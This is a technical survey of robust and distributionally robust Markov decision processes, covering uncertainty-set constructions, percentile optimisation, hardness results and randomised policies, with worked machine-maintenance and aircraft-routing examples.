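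When each state-action pair has a 95% confidence region, the joint confidence level for the whole transition kernel can be much lower. With 64 states and two actions there are 128 pairs, and if their errors are independent, the chance that all 128 regions contain the true probabilities is about 0.1%. Reaching 95% overall requires a confidence level of about 99.96% for each region. The bound can still hold when some regions do not contain the true probabilities, because it is enough for the worst expected value in each set to be no higher than the true expected value.

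The chi-square calibration is also a large-sample approximation, and Petrik and Russell point out that likelihood sets come without finite-sample guarantees. They describe an L1 ball that has one. For an overall error probability of η, its radius is

√( (2/n) log(S A 2^S / η) ).

With 100 observations and a 5% error probability, this allows the machine's breakdown probability to be as high as 0.37 instead of 0.28. For larger problems, the factor 2^S makes the radius grow roughly as the square root of the number of states.

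Petrik and Russell's main objection is that confidence regions are larger than they need to be. A region that contains the true distribution protects every policy and every set of state values at once, while the planner needs protection only for the policy finally chosen. In the earlier example with 1,000 transitions spread over 100 next states, separate intervals allowed the fifty worst states a total probability of 0.8. A 95% relative-entropy ball allows 0.67, which is still 11 standard errors above the estimate. Entropy sets therefore reduce the excess caution but do not remove it.

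The guarantee also gives no protection if the kernel has moved outside the set since the planner compiled the records.

### Tests on storms and random problems

In a path-planning example in their 2005 journal article, Nilim and El Ghaoui report that the robust strategy has a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary one, even when the planner can only roughly guess the level of uncertainty. *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, addresses a similar problem and reports that weather caused about 80% of air traffic delay in the United States in June 2000 and June 2001. About three quarters of predicted storms did not appear, and forecasters detected only 28% of the storms that did.

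In their test, an aircraft flies 360 nautical miles at 480 knots. A zone that may be stormy, 384 miles wide and 8 miles deep, lies across the route, starting 160 miles from the origin. Every 15 minutes the crew gets an update and can change course. A storm persists to the next update with probability 0.8, and a clear zone stays clear with probability 0.75. The records contain 100 transitions from each state.

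Avoiding the zone, which was the practice at the time, makes the trip 51.5% longer than the direct route. If the probabilities are exactly right, the ordinary MDP policy and the robust one both reduce the expected delay to about 8%. If the probabilities may be wrong, the ordinary policy's delay is at least 25.1%, and Nilim and colleagues report almost 10% less delay for the robust policy. Computing the robust policy took 8.32 seconds, compared with 3.83 seconds for the ordinary one.

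These delays are worst cases within the uncertainty set, where the robust policy does at least as well as any other by construction. Nilim and colleagues also do not say which confidence level the 25.1% corresponds to. The log-likelihood of the records is −106.3 at the estimated probabilities, and a 95% region for both rows of the transition table would extend down to −109.3. Their plot extends to about −260, far beyond any ordinary confidence region.

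The test also enlarges the uncertainty set in a way similar to the one economists argued about. In the likelihood region for the entire table, the two rows share one allowance for departing from the records, so the region is not sa-rectangular. Nilim and colleagues replace it with a separate region for each row, each with the full allowance. At the 95% level, the adversary can then raise the chance that a storm persists to 0.885 and the chance of a new storm to 0.36 at the same time, although the two changes together use twice the shared allowance.

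Iyengar tested relative-entropy sets on optimal stopping problems, in which the planner decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or pay to continue. He randomly generated chains of 100 or 200 states, with horizons of 10 or 20 steps, and estimated each chain from a simulated path that averaged at least 10,000 observations per state. At the 95% level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one on the estimated chain, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case within the set. Iyengar attributed this to the two policies differing in only a few critical states. He did not compare the policies on the true chain, which would have shown whether the protection justified the lower reward.

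Iyengar also timed value iteration on the random discounted problems for which he had counted sweeps, using chi-square sets and varying the number of states:

| States | Ordinary (seconds) | Robust (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 600 | 9.4 | 17.7 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 | 84.0 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 136.4 | 649.5 | 4.8 |

The ratio stayed below the logarithm of the number of states, as Iyengar expected. But it grew almost sevenfold between 200 and 2,000 states, while the logarithm grew by less than half. Iyengar noticed that the measured times were getting closer to the predicted upper limit, and warned that he had not yet optimised the code enough to trust the run times completely.

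## Over-cautious policies, hardness results and s-rectangular sets, 2007 to 2013

Once planners could solve sa-rectangular problems efficiently, researchers began to complain that the resulting policies were too cautious. An sa-rectangular set lets the adversary pick the worst distribution for every state-action pair at once. The kernel these distributions form together may be implausible even when each one is plausible on its own.

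Suppose a machine passes through ten stages of wear, each with its own chance of breakdown, and the owner has recorded 20 breakdowns in 100 periods at each stage. If each stage has its own 95% likelihood region, its chance of breakdown can be as high as 0.285, and the adversary sets all ten chances to that value. If the owner spends about equal time in each stage, the return depends mainly on the average of the ten chances. The estimate of that average is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.013, so 0.285 is more than six standard errors above it. A single 95% region for all ten chances together allows an average of about 0.26, and a one-sided 95% limit on the average itself is 0.22.

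### Percentile optimisation

Delage and Mannor proposed to limit the caution directly. Their 2007 conference paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, introduced a percentile criterion as a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain model. The full treatment is by Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. The planner starts with a probability distribution over models, chooses a tolerated risk ε, and solves

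maximise y over policies π and numbers y, subject to Prob[ R(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.05, the planner looks for the policy that guarantees the highest return across models with a total probability of 95%, and ignores its return in the remaining 5%.

Suppose the owner of the two-state machine at first considers every breakdown probability for *run* equally likely, then sees 20 breakdowns in 100 periods. Running is then the better policy with 73% probability. At 70% confidence, running guarantees 49.4 and maintaining guarantees 48.8, so the owner runs the machine. At 90% confidence, running guarantees only 43.4, so the owner maintains it.

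When only one number is unknown, the percentile problem is a robust MDP whose uncertainty set ends at the 70% or 90% quantile. A robust policy built on a confidence region also gives a percentile guarantee, but the guarantee often holds with much higher probability than required, because the policy can still achieve the guaranteed value under kernels outside the region. The percentile planner in effect searches all sets of probability 1 − ε for the one with the highest max-min value. That set depends on the policy and is usually not a product of separate sets.

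Delage and Mannor proved that percentile optimisation is NP-hard in general, even if only the rewards are uncertain. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose there are 100 equally likely models and the tolerated risk is 10%. The planner has to choose which ten models to ignore, and there are about 17 trillion ways to do so.

They also found a case that is easy to solve, in which the planner knows the kernel and the errors in the rewards follow a normal distribution. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The return is then Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in the rewards and therefore normally distributed too. If its mean is m and its standard deviation is σ, the return that holds with probability 1 − ε is

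m − zσ,

where z is a quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. The mean is linear in x and σ is convex in x, so for any ε up to one half this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

Randomising can help under this criterion for the same reason that diversifying helps an investor. If two actions have equal average costs and independent errors with equal variance, taking each half the time cuts the standard deviation by about 30%.

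Percentile optimisation addresses the complaint about excessive caution, but it needs a prior distribution over models and is rarely tractable when the kernel is uncertain. Planners who wanted an exact recursion had to look for larger classes of uncertainty sets than the sa-rectangular ones. The obvious candidate was a joint confidence region for the whole kernel, which does not factor by state or by state-action pair.

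### Why the worst case of a single policy can be NP-hard

The satisfiability encoding described earlier shows that general uncertainty sets make the problem hard. Grand-Clément presents another proof, by Joel Goh and coauthors, that makes it easier to see what the adversary is doing. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Given n towns and the one-way roads between them, the task is to decide whether a round trip can visit every town exactly once.

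Let each town be a state with only one action. The process starts in the home town, and the planner earns 1 in every period spent there. The adversary may choose any kernel that uses only the existing roads and for which the probabilities of moving into each town from the other towns sum to 1. These conditions are linear, so the uncertainty set is a convex polytope.

The adversary wants to keep the process away from home. Let τ be the random number of periods until the first return. Each return starts the process afresh, so the planner's return is

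1 + E[γ^τ] + E[γ^τ]² + … = 1 / (1 − E[γ^τ]).

The condition on incoming probabilities means that, in the long run, the process spends equal time in every town it can reach from home. The average of τ is therefore the number of those towns, which is at most n. Because γ^τ is a convex function of τ, its average is at least γ raised to the average of τ, so E[γ^τ] ≥ γⁿ. The planner's return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ).

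A round trip through all the towns attains this bound because τ is always n. With four towns and γ = 0.9, the return is 2.91. If the process instead jumps to one of the four towns at random each period, the average of τ is still 4, but the return is 3.25, because coming back early raises the return more than coming back late lowers it.

Conversely, if some kernel attains the bound, then τ must always equal n. By a theorem of Birkhoff, any kernel in this set is a mixture of deterministic kernels, in which each town has exactly one successor and one predecessor. If any kernel in the mixture led back home in fewer than n steps, the process would have a positive chance of returning early, so each of them must be a round trip through all the towns.

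So the worst-case return is 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when a round trip exists, and a fast algorithm for computing it would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. As in the satisfiability encoding, the problem is hard because the adversary's choice in one town restricts its choices in others.

Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) point out in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that this matters for statistics, because the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular.

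### When the best action depends on where the process started

When an uncertainty set links states, the best action in a state can also stop being well defined. One of Grand-Clément's examples lasts one period and has two states, here called North and South, whose average rewards both depend on an unknown number p between 0 and 1. In North, the better action earns 1 − p on average. In South, the planner can play safe and earn 0, or gamble and earn 2p − 1 on average.

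If the process starts in South, the adversary can answer any gambling with p = 0, so the planner should play safe. Now suppose a fair coin decides the starting state. Playing safe in South gives an average of (1 − p)/2, which falls to 0 when p is 1. Gambling half the time in South gives

(1 − p)/2 + (2p − 1)/4 = 1/4

whatever p is. The gamble does well exactly when North does badly, so it works as a hedge, like the green balls in Ellsberg's urn. The best way to act in South therefore depends on whether the process could have started in North. No policy is best for every starting distribution, and a recursion that attaches one best action to each state cannot find the right answer.

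### A policy that learns from its first move

Learning cannot raise the max-min value in sa-rectangular problems, but it can for more general sets, as another of Grand-Clément's examples shows. From a starting state, the process moves to a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0, and then returns to the start. There are two actions and two possible kernels. Under one kernel, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad state. Under the other, the actions are swapped.

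A stationary policy can do no better than to toss a fair coin every time, because the adversary would choose the kernel that punishes any other mixture. With γ = 0.9, the visits to the good or bad state occur in periods 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the guaranteed return is

½ × 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 2.37.

A policy that remembers the past tosses the coin once. If the first action it tries leads to the good state, it repeats that action forever, and otherwise it switches to the other action forever. Only the first visit is left to chance, and the guarantee is

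0.9 × (½ + 0.81/0.19) = 4.29.

A planner who knew the kernel from the start would earn 4.74, so ignorance costs only 0.45.

This planner needs to remember only one fact, but Ho and colleagues note that for general sets every optimal policy may have to randomise and use the history. For an approximate solution, the planner can stop using the history once discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all rewards after period 66 are together worth less than 0.01. But in 66 periods even this small process has 33 decision points, each with two actions and two possible results, so there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ conceivable histories.

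In this example the unknown affects only one state, so the adversary's choices in different states are independent. The planner gains from learning because the set contains only two kernels and no mixtures of them. If the adversary could also use their average, under which both actions lead to the good state half the time, the planner would have nothing to learn and every policy would earn 2.37.

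### Sets that link the actions of one state

These examples suggest a middle way, in which the adversary's choices in different states remain independent but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Yann Le Tallec studied uncertainty sets of this kind in a 2007 doctoral thesis. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem developed the theory in full in a 2013 article, also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, which they had circulated as a working paper in May 2010.

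An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it has the form

U = { P : the table of distributions P(· | s, a) for all actions a is in U(s), for every s }.

Each element of U(s) is a table with one distribution for each action in state s. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but the converse does not hold.

Ou and Bi credit Le Tallec with interpreting the difference between sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets as one of timing. In the sa-rectangular game, the adversary sees the planner's action and then picks the worst distribution for it. In the s-rectangular game, it must choose a distribution for every action in the state before it sees which one the planner takes. Ou and Bi conclude that s-rectangular sets generally lead to less conservative policies because an adversary that must commit first is weaker.

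This makes a difference only in some problems. Suppose the machine's owner knows that the breakdown chance under *run* is at most 0.4 and that maintenance always cuts it to a quarter. The resulting set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. The worst table is still 0.4 for *run* and 0.1 for *maintain*, because a high breakdown chance is bad for both actions, so the guarantee is still 38.5.

Now suppose instead that the estimates are 0.2 and 0.05, as in the first section, and that the adversary may raise them by a total of 0.2, divided between the two actions as it likes. Such a limit is reasonable when the two estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction at once. The table gives the guarantee for three stationary policies, first when the total is shared and then when the adversary may add 0.2 to each of the chances:

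| Policy when Working | Guarantee, shared total of 0.2 | Guarantee, 0.2 for each action | Return if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 20.6 | 20.6 | 54.2 |
| Always maintain | 12.2 | 12.2 | 48.8 |
| Toss a fair coin | 32.9 | 16.6 | 51.7 |

When the two actions share one total allowance, the owner's best policy is to toss a coin between them. If the owner always chooses *run*, the adversary uses its whole allowance there. If the owner chooses each action half the time, every 0.01 the adversary adds to either action's breakdown chance raises the average breakdown chance by only 0.005. Randomizing doesn't help when each action has its own allowance, because the adversary can then damage both fully.

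### The s-rectangular Bellman equation

The planner may now need to randomise, so the maximum in the Bellman equation runs over mixtures of actions. Let π(a) be the probability of action a. Then

V(s) = max over π of [ min over p in U(s) of Σ π(a) ( r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | a) V(s′) ) ],

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The right-hand side is a contraction for the same reason as before, so the equation has exactly one solution. It remains to show that V is the max-min value when each U(s) is convex, closed and bounded.

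A policy that plays the maximising mixture in every state guarantees V. In each period, the adversary's best table gives the policy exactly V(s) and any other table gives it at least as much, so the guarantee holds over any number of periods.

To show that no policy guarantees more, the earlier proof put together the worst distributions for each state-action pair. That no longer works, because the worst distributions for different actions may not belong to the same table. The minimax theorem closes the gap. For fixed V, the sum inside the brackets is linear in the mixture π and linear in the table p, and both come from convex sets. In that case, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference:

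V(s) = min over p in U(s) of [ max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | a) V(s′) ) ].

The planner moves second in this version and has no reason to randomise, so the maximum is over single actions. The adversary can choose each state's table independently, so one minimising table from each state gives a kernel P\* in U. Under P\*, the last equation is the ordinary Bellman equation, so V is the highest return that any policy can achieve, even one that uses the whole history.

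The planner and the adversary can each choose separately in every state, so the minimax theorem applies one state at a time, even though it does not apply to the full return R(π, P).

Only this last step needs convexity. For a fixed policy, the adversary still faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the tables in U(s), and U(s) need not be convex. Without convexity, the s-rectangular equation still gives the best stationary policy, but a policy that is not stationary may do better. In the example with two kernels, the equation gives 2.37, while the learning policy earns 4.29. If the adversary must move first and choose one of the two kernels, the planner earns 4.74. Adding all mixtures of the kernels to the set lowers both 4.29 and 4.74 to 2.37 and makes the recursion exact, but a planner who is sure that one of the two models is true then gives up 1.92, the difference between 4.29 and 2.37.

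### Why the planner may have to randomise

The clearest demonstration is Grand-Clément's example with two states and a discount factor of 1/2. In the first state, the planner has two actions. Each either leaves the process there with no reward or moves it permanently to the second state. Counting all later rewards, moving with the first action is worth 1 and moving with the second is worth 2. The first action moves the process with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Any p from 0 to 1 is allowed, so the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular.

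Always taking the first action guarantees nothing, because the adversary sets p to 0 and the process never moves. Always taking the second guarantees nothing either, because the adversary sets p to 1. If the planner takes the first action with probability x, the value of the first state is

2[ xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p) ] / [ 1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) ].

This is a ratio of two linear functions of p, so its lowest value is at p = 0 or p = 1, where it equals 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) and 2x/(1 + x) respectively. The first of these falls as x rises and the second increases, so the best x makes them equal. This gives

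x² + 2x − 2 = 0,

with the solution x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The guarantee is 0.845, compared with 0 for either action alone.

If the adversary moves first, its best choice is also p = √3 − 1. Both actions score 0.845 against this p, so always taking the first action is optimal for this kernel, but that policy guarantees only 0. Planning for the worst kernel is therefore not enough to find a robust policy. The adversary's best p here lies strictly inside its range, whereas against a fixed policy the adversary can always do its worst at a corner of the set.

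The best policy has irrational probabilities even though every number in the problem is rational. Value iteration approximates it to any desired accuracy, with the error shrinking by the usual factor of γ per sweep. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez study the separate problem of deciding whether the exact value reaches a given threshold when the uncertainty sets are polytopes.

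Grand-Clément proves that if the tables in U(s) vary in d independent directions, some optimal mixture randomises over at most d + 1 actions. With a single unknown number, as above, two actions are enough, however many the planner has.

Some users may not accept a randomised policy. Grand-Clément mentions health care, where it would be hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator picks the treatment. According to *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024), Li and Shapiro showed that a deterministic policy is still optimal exactly when there is a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating. The machine whose maintenance always cuts the risk to a quarter is such a case. In other problems, a deterministic policy with a little memory may do nearly as well as a randomised one. Against the shared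 total of 0.2, an owner who alternates between running and maintaining, starting with running, guarantees 31.8, only about 1 less than the coin toss, provided that the true breakdown chances do not change over time.

### A confidence region from one observed history

Nilim and El Ghaoui had calibrated a separate likelihood region for each row of the kernel. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem built one region for the whole kernel from a single record of states and actions produced by an earlier policy. Wiesemann describes the construction in three steps in his lecture slides, *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*.

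The planner first writes down a structural set, which contains the kernels that are possible before looking at any data. It can rule out impossible transitions, or state that two transitions have the same unknown probability. The second step is to compute the likelihood of the record under each kernel, which is the product of the probabilities of all the observed transitions and actions. The earlier policy's probabilities do not depend on the kernel, so the planner does not need to know them. The third step keeps every kernel in the structural set whose log-likelihood is within δ of the maximum. If n(s, a) is the number of times that action a was taken in state s, and f is the observed frequency of each next state, and no structural restriction rules out f, this condition is

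Σ n(s, a) D( f(· | s, a) ‖ p(· | s, a) ) ≤ δ, with the sum over all state-action pairs.

The theorem requires that the earlier policy keep visiting every state-action pair as the record grows. Suppose δ is half the 1 − β quantile of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each unknown number in the structural set. Then, as the record grows, the region shrinks towards the true kernel, and the probability that it contains the true kernel approaches 1 − β. Structural knowledge makes the region smaller from the start. For a 95% region, the quantile is 5.99 with two unknown numbers, but 3.84 if the planner knows they are equal.

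In the machine example, a joint region gives a better guarantee than separate regions. Suppose the record has 100 periods of running with 20 breakdowns and 100 periods of maintenance with 5 breakdowns. Only the Working state has unknown probabilities, so the joint 95% region is already s-rectangular, with δ = 3.0. The best policy runs the machine 43% of the time and guarantees 39.8. With two separate regions, one for each action, at the same joint confidence of 95%, the best policy always runs the machine and guarantees only 36.5. If the estimates are exactly right, the mixed policy earns 51.3, which is 2.9 less than always running.

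With more than one uncertain state, the region is no longer s-rectangular, because all the states share the allowance δ. When Wiesemann and colleagues need the recursion, they enlarge the region to a product of separate sets. The confidence level still holds because the larger set contains the region, and the resulting problems are what they call "tractable conic programs of moderate size". But the enlargement can bring back the excess caution. In the machine with ten stages of wear, the joint 95% region allowed an average breakdown chance of up to 0.26. If each stage may use the whole allowance, the adversary can set all ten chances to 0.40. Ten regions calibrated separately, with a joint confidence of 95%, would limit each chance to 0.33. An s-rectangular set can exclude implausible combinations across the actions of one state, but not across states. Excluding implausible combinations across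 states while keeping the recursion exact requires other kinds of structure, such as the sets in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

Wiesemann's slides also include a test in which robust planning helps even though the planner's model is crude. The task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, and a run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the planner rounds them to a grid. With 15 values for each of the four variables, or 50,625 states, the nominal policy kept the pole up for 32.67 seconds per run. With 10 values, or 10,000 states, it lasted 2.45 seconds, while a robust policy lasted 15.77. In a second experiment, where the errors came from estimating the model instead, the nominal policy lasted 4.68 seconds and the robust one 15.76. In both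 cases the robust policy lasted a little under half as long as the nominal policy did with the finer grid.

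## Uncertain distributions over models: Xu and Mannor's distributionally robust MDP, 2010 to 2016

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a model between the robust MDP, which ignores how likely each kernel is, and percentile optimisation, which needs a complete prior distribution over kernels. In their model the kernel is random, and the planner knows only a few facts about its distribution, for example that a breakdown chance lies in some narrow range with at least 90% probability. All the distributions that agree with these facts form the ambiguity set C, and the planner solves

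max over π of [ min over μ in C of E[ R(π, P) ] ], where P is random with distribution μ.

The adversary picks a distribution μ from C, a kernel P is drawn from μ, and the process then moves according to P. If C contains a single distribution, the adversary has no choice and the planner maximises an average over kernels. If C contains every distribution on an uncertainty set U, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst kernel in U, and the problem is an ordinary robust MDP.

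### Distributionally robust optimisation before 2010

The idea of guarding against the worst distribution came from inventory theory. In 1958 Herbert Scarf considered a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand, and who knows only the mean m and the standard deviation σ of that demand. Scarf found the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution that has this mean and standard deviation. If k is the profit on a sold unit divided by the loss on an unsold one, the order is

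m + (σ/2)(√k − 1/√k),

unless demand varies so much that ordering nothing is safer. Suppose a unit costs 2 and sells for 10, so k is 4, and demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The seller should order 115. The worst distribution for that order has a demand of 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2, which gives an expected profit of 720. Ordering 100 would guarantee only 700. Later researchers replaced exactly known moments with estimates. Delage and Ye, in 2010, used sets of distributions whose mean and covariance lie close to values computed from data. Ou and Bi credit Xu and Mannor with bringing this approach to MDPs.

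### Nested sets and independent states

Xu and Mannor represent the planner's knowledge with nested sets. For each state s, they take sets O₁ ⊆ O₂ ⊆ … ⊆ Oₙ of possible tables, where a table lists one next-state distribution per action, and numbers α₁ ≤ α₂ ≤ … ≤ αₙ = 1. The ambiguity set C(s) contains every distribution over tables that gives each Oᵢ a probability of at least αᵢ. The outermost set has probability 1, so it serves as the usual uncertainty set, and the inner sets describe where the table probably lies. Xu and Mannor argue that this information is easy to obtain, because many methods estimate confidence regions and a planner can compute them at several confidence levels.

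They also assume that the tables of different states are independent random quantities, and that the adversary chooses the distribution for each state separately. Within one state's table, the entries for different actions may still depend on each other, as in an s-rectangular set. Independence between states excludes a common cause, such as a cold winter that raises the breakdown chance at every stage of a machine's wear.

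For a finite horizon, the planner makes a separate copy of each state for each period, so the process visits no copy twice. Backward induction then starts from a final value of zero and computes

V_t(s) = max over π of [ min over μ in C(s) of E Σ π(a) ( r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | a) V_{t+1}(s′) ) ],

where π is a mixture of actions, p is the random table with distribution μ, and E is the average over p.

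The infinite-horizon problem has two versions. In the non-stationary version, the adversary may choose a new distribution from C(s) at every visit to s, which suits a system that changes with time. In the stationary version, it must use the same distribution at every visit, but the table can still change because a new one is drawn from that distribution each time.

### Why only the mean kernel matters

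Suppose the kernel P_t in each period t is random and independent of the kernels in other periods, with entrywise mean M_t. Then every policy, including one that uses the whole history, has the same expected return as it would if the kernels were M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on.

To prove this, fix the starting state and consider a path of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T. Given the kernels, its probability is the product over t of

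π(a_t | history up to s_t) × P_t(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The planner sees states and actions but not kernels, so the policy's factors do not depend on which kernels are drawn. The remaining factors come from different periods and are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, and averaging over the kernels replaces each P_t by M_t. Every finite path therefore has the same probability as under the mean kernels, and the expected discounted return is also the same.

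If a fair coin sets the breakdown probability to 0.1 or 0.3 and chance then decides whether the machine breaks, the machine breaks with probability 0.2. An observer who sees only breakdowns cannot tell this machine from one with a constant breakdown probability of 0.2.

Let M(s) be the set of mean tables that the distributions in C(s) can produce. The adversary influences the return only through these means, and it chooses them separately in each state. The planner therefore faces an s-rectangular robust MDP whose uncertainty set is the product of the sets M(s). Each M(s) is convex, because if two distributions meet the probability limits, so does any mixture of them, and the mean of the mixture is the same mixture of their means. M(s) is also closed and bounded if the outermost set is closed and bounded and the sets Oᵢ are closed.

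All the results for convex s-rectangular sets then carry over. In the proof for those sets, the adversary could choose a new table in every period, but the worst table for each state turned out to be the same in every period. An adversary who must reuse one distribution can therefore do as much damage as one who may vary it, so the stationary and non-stationary versions have the same value.

For nested sets, the adversary's best choice is easy to describe. Fix the mixture of actions and the next-state values, and let mᵢ be the lowest score that any table in Oᵢ gives. Larger sets allow lower scores, so m₁ ≥ m₂ ≥ … ≥ mₙ. The worst average score is

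α₁m₁ + (α₂ − α₁)m₂ + … + (αₙ − αₙ₋₁)mₙ.

The adversary would put all the probability on the worst table in Oₙ, but the limits force it to keep at least α₁ inside O₁, at least α₂ inside O₂, and so on. It can move any excess over the required amount in a set to the worst table of the next larger set without raising the score. Evaluating a mixture of actions therefore means solving n ordinary inner problems, one for each set, instead of one.

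### The machine with partial probabilities

Suppose the owner believes that the breakdown chance of *run* lies between 0.18 and 0.22 with probability at least 90%, and always lies between 0 and 0.4. For *maintain*, the corresponding ranges are 0.04 to 0.06 and 0 to 0.1. Both breakdown chances take new random values in every period.

A higher breakdown chance is always worse, so the adversary puts 90% of the probability at the top of the inner range and the remaining 10% at the top of the outer range. The worst means are

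run: 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.238

maintain: 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.064.

With these means, always running is worth (10 − 18 × 0.238)/(0.1 + 0.09 × 0.238), or 47.1, and always maintaining is worth 45.8, so the owner should run the machine.

| What the owner guards against | Breakdown chance, *run* | Value of always running | Breakdown chance, *maintain* | Value of always maintaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
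| Nothing (the estimates) | 0.2 | 54.2 | 0.05 | 48.8 |
| The worst values in the inner ranges | 0.22 | 50.4 | 0.06 | 46.7 |
| The worst distribution | 0.238 | 47.1 | 0.064 | 45.8 |
| The worst values in the outer ranges | 0.4 | 20.6 | 0.1 | 38.5 |

An owner who uses only the outer ranges maintains the machine. Adding the 90% statement about the inner ranges reverses that decision, although both models still allow a breakdown chance of 0.4. Maintaining for one period and running from then on scores 46.9, only 0.1 less than always running. If the owner could guarantee only 80% probability for the inner ranges, the worst means would be 0.256 and 0.068, and maintaining would score 45.0 against 43.8 for running. The decision changes at about 85%, so the owner needs to know the probability of the inner ranges fairly well.

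The 47.1 is also a weaker guarantee than the robust owner's 38.5. It is an average over the random draw of the model as well as over breakdowns, and it holds only if the 90% statement is true.

### When chance draws the kernel only once

With the normal approximation, about 1,100 recorded periods of running, 20% of them ending in a breakdown, give a 90% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.22 for the breakdown probability. This interval expresses uncertainty about one fixed number, so a machine with a breakdown probability of 0.22 today has the same probability tomorrow. Xu and Mannor offer confidence regions as a source for their sets, but these regions usually describe a kernel that is drawn once and then stays fixed, whereas the reduction requires a new draw at each visit.

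The proof fails at the step that takes the average of the product. Suppose the breakdown chance of a running machine is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. If that chance is drawn anew each period, the machine gets through two periods without a breakdown with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If it is drawn only once, the probability is the average of 1 and 0.36, or 0.68, which is higher because a good first period is now evidence that the second will be good.

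Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish "resampled" from "static" kernels. They illustrate the difference with a process that earns 1 in every period until it ends and continues with probability X, which is uniform between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a new X in each period, the expected return is 1/(1 − 0.45), or 1.82. If X is drawn once and kept, the expected return is the average of 1/(1 − 0.9X), or 2.56, which is higher because the process lasts a long time when X is high.

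If the process loses 1 per period instead, the return is −1.82 with new draws and −2.56 with a single draw, so the mean kernel can also make a plan look better than it is. The error grows if the planner knows only that X has a mean of 1/2, because the adversary then has more freedom. With new draws, the return is still −1.82 whatever the adversary does. With a single draw, the adversary can make X either 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives an average return of −5.5, halfway between −1 and −10. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, suggest the value from backward induction as a lower bound for a stationary model that is too hard to solve. The bound is valid if the adversary must reuse one distribution and a new kernel is drawn from it each period, but not if a single drawn kernel persists.

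The planner can also learn about a kernel that persists. In the earlier example with a good state, a bad state and two possible kernels, every policy earns 2.37 if a fair coin picks the kernel anew in each period. If one toss fixes the kernel for all periods, the policy that remembers its first result earns 4.29. The best action then depends on the past, and a recursion over the original states cannot find it. The planner would have to add its current beliefs about the kernel to the state.

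Solving the single-draw problem exactly is hard even when the planner knows the distribution. In a multi-model MDP, the planner has a list of candidate kernels with a weight for each and maximises the weighted average return. Benyamine and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard if the kernel is static, but that dynamic programming solves it efficiently if the kernel is resampled. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, developed a branch-and-cut method and a branch-and-bound method over policies for the static version, and compared them on machine maintenance problems.

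The error from wrongly assuming new draws can still be small. For the machine with the 90% statement, a single draw raises the guarantee of always running from 47.1 to 47.4. Learning could not raise the guarantee above 49.2, because even an owner who knew both chances in advance would average only 49.2 if the two bad cases always came together. New draws are a natural assumption when conditions vary from one period to the next, as with the weather or the batch of raw material. New draws and a single draw are equivalent when the process never returns to a state, because it then uses each random table only once.

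### Yu and Xu's more general sets

Nested sets describe a quantity with one likely region and less likely surroundings. They don't suit a machine whose breakdown chance is near 0.1 with good spare parts and near 0.3 with bad ones, because any convex set containing both regions also contains everything between them. Yu and Xu therefore allowed the sets to be either nested or disjoint, with upper and lower limits on the probability of each. They took this framework from a 2014 article on single-stage problems by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Sim. An article on Yu and Xu's work appeared in a control journal in 2016.

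Their sets can also include linear conditions on means, and they express other conditions in this form by adding auxiliary random variables. For example, to require that a reward r with mean m has a variance of at most 4, they add a variable u that is always at least (r − m)² and has a mean of 4. The pair (r, u) must then lie in a convex set, and the mean of u must satisfy a linear equation.

The adversary now chooses a probability distribution on a continuous set, so its problem is a linear program with infinitely many unknowns. The dual has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints, which a second use of duality removes. The result is one convex problem for each state, whose solution is the planner's best mixture of actions. Software can solve it in polynomial time if linear, quadratic or semidefinite inequalities describe the sets. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for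 Sequential Decision Making* (2018) combined conditions on moments with limits on a statistical distance.

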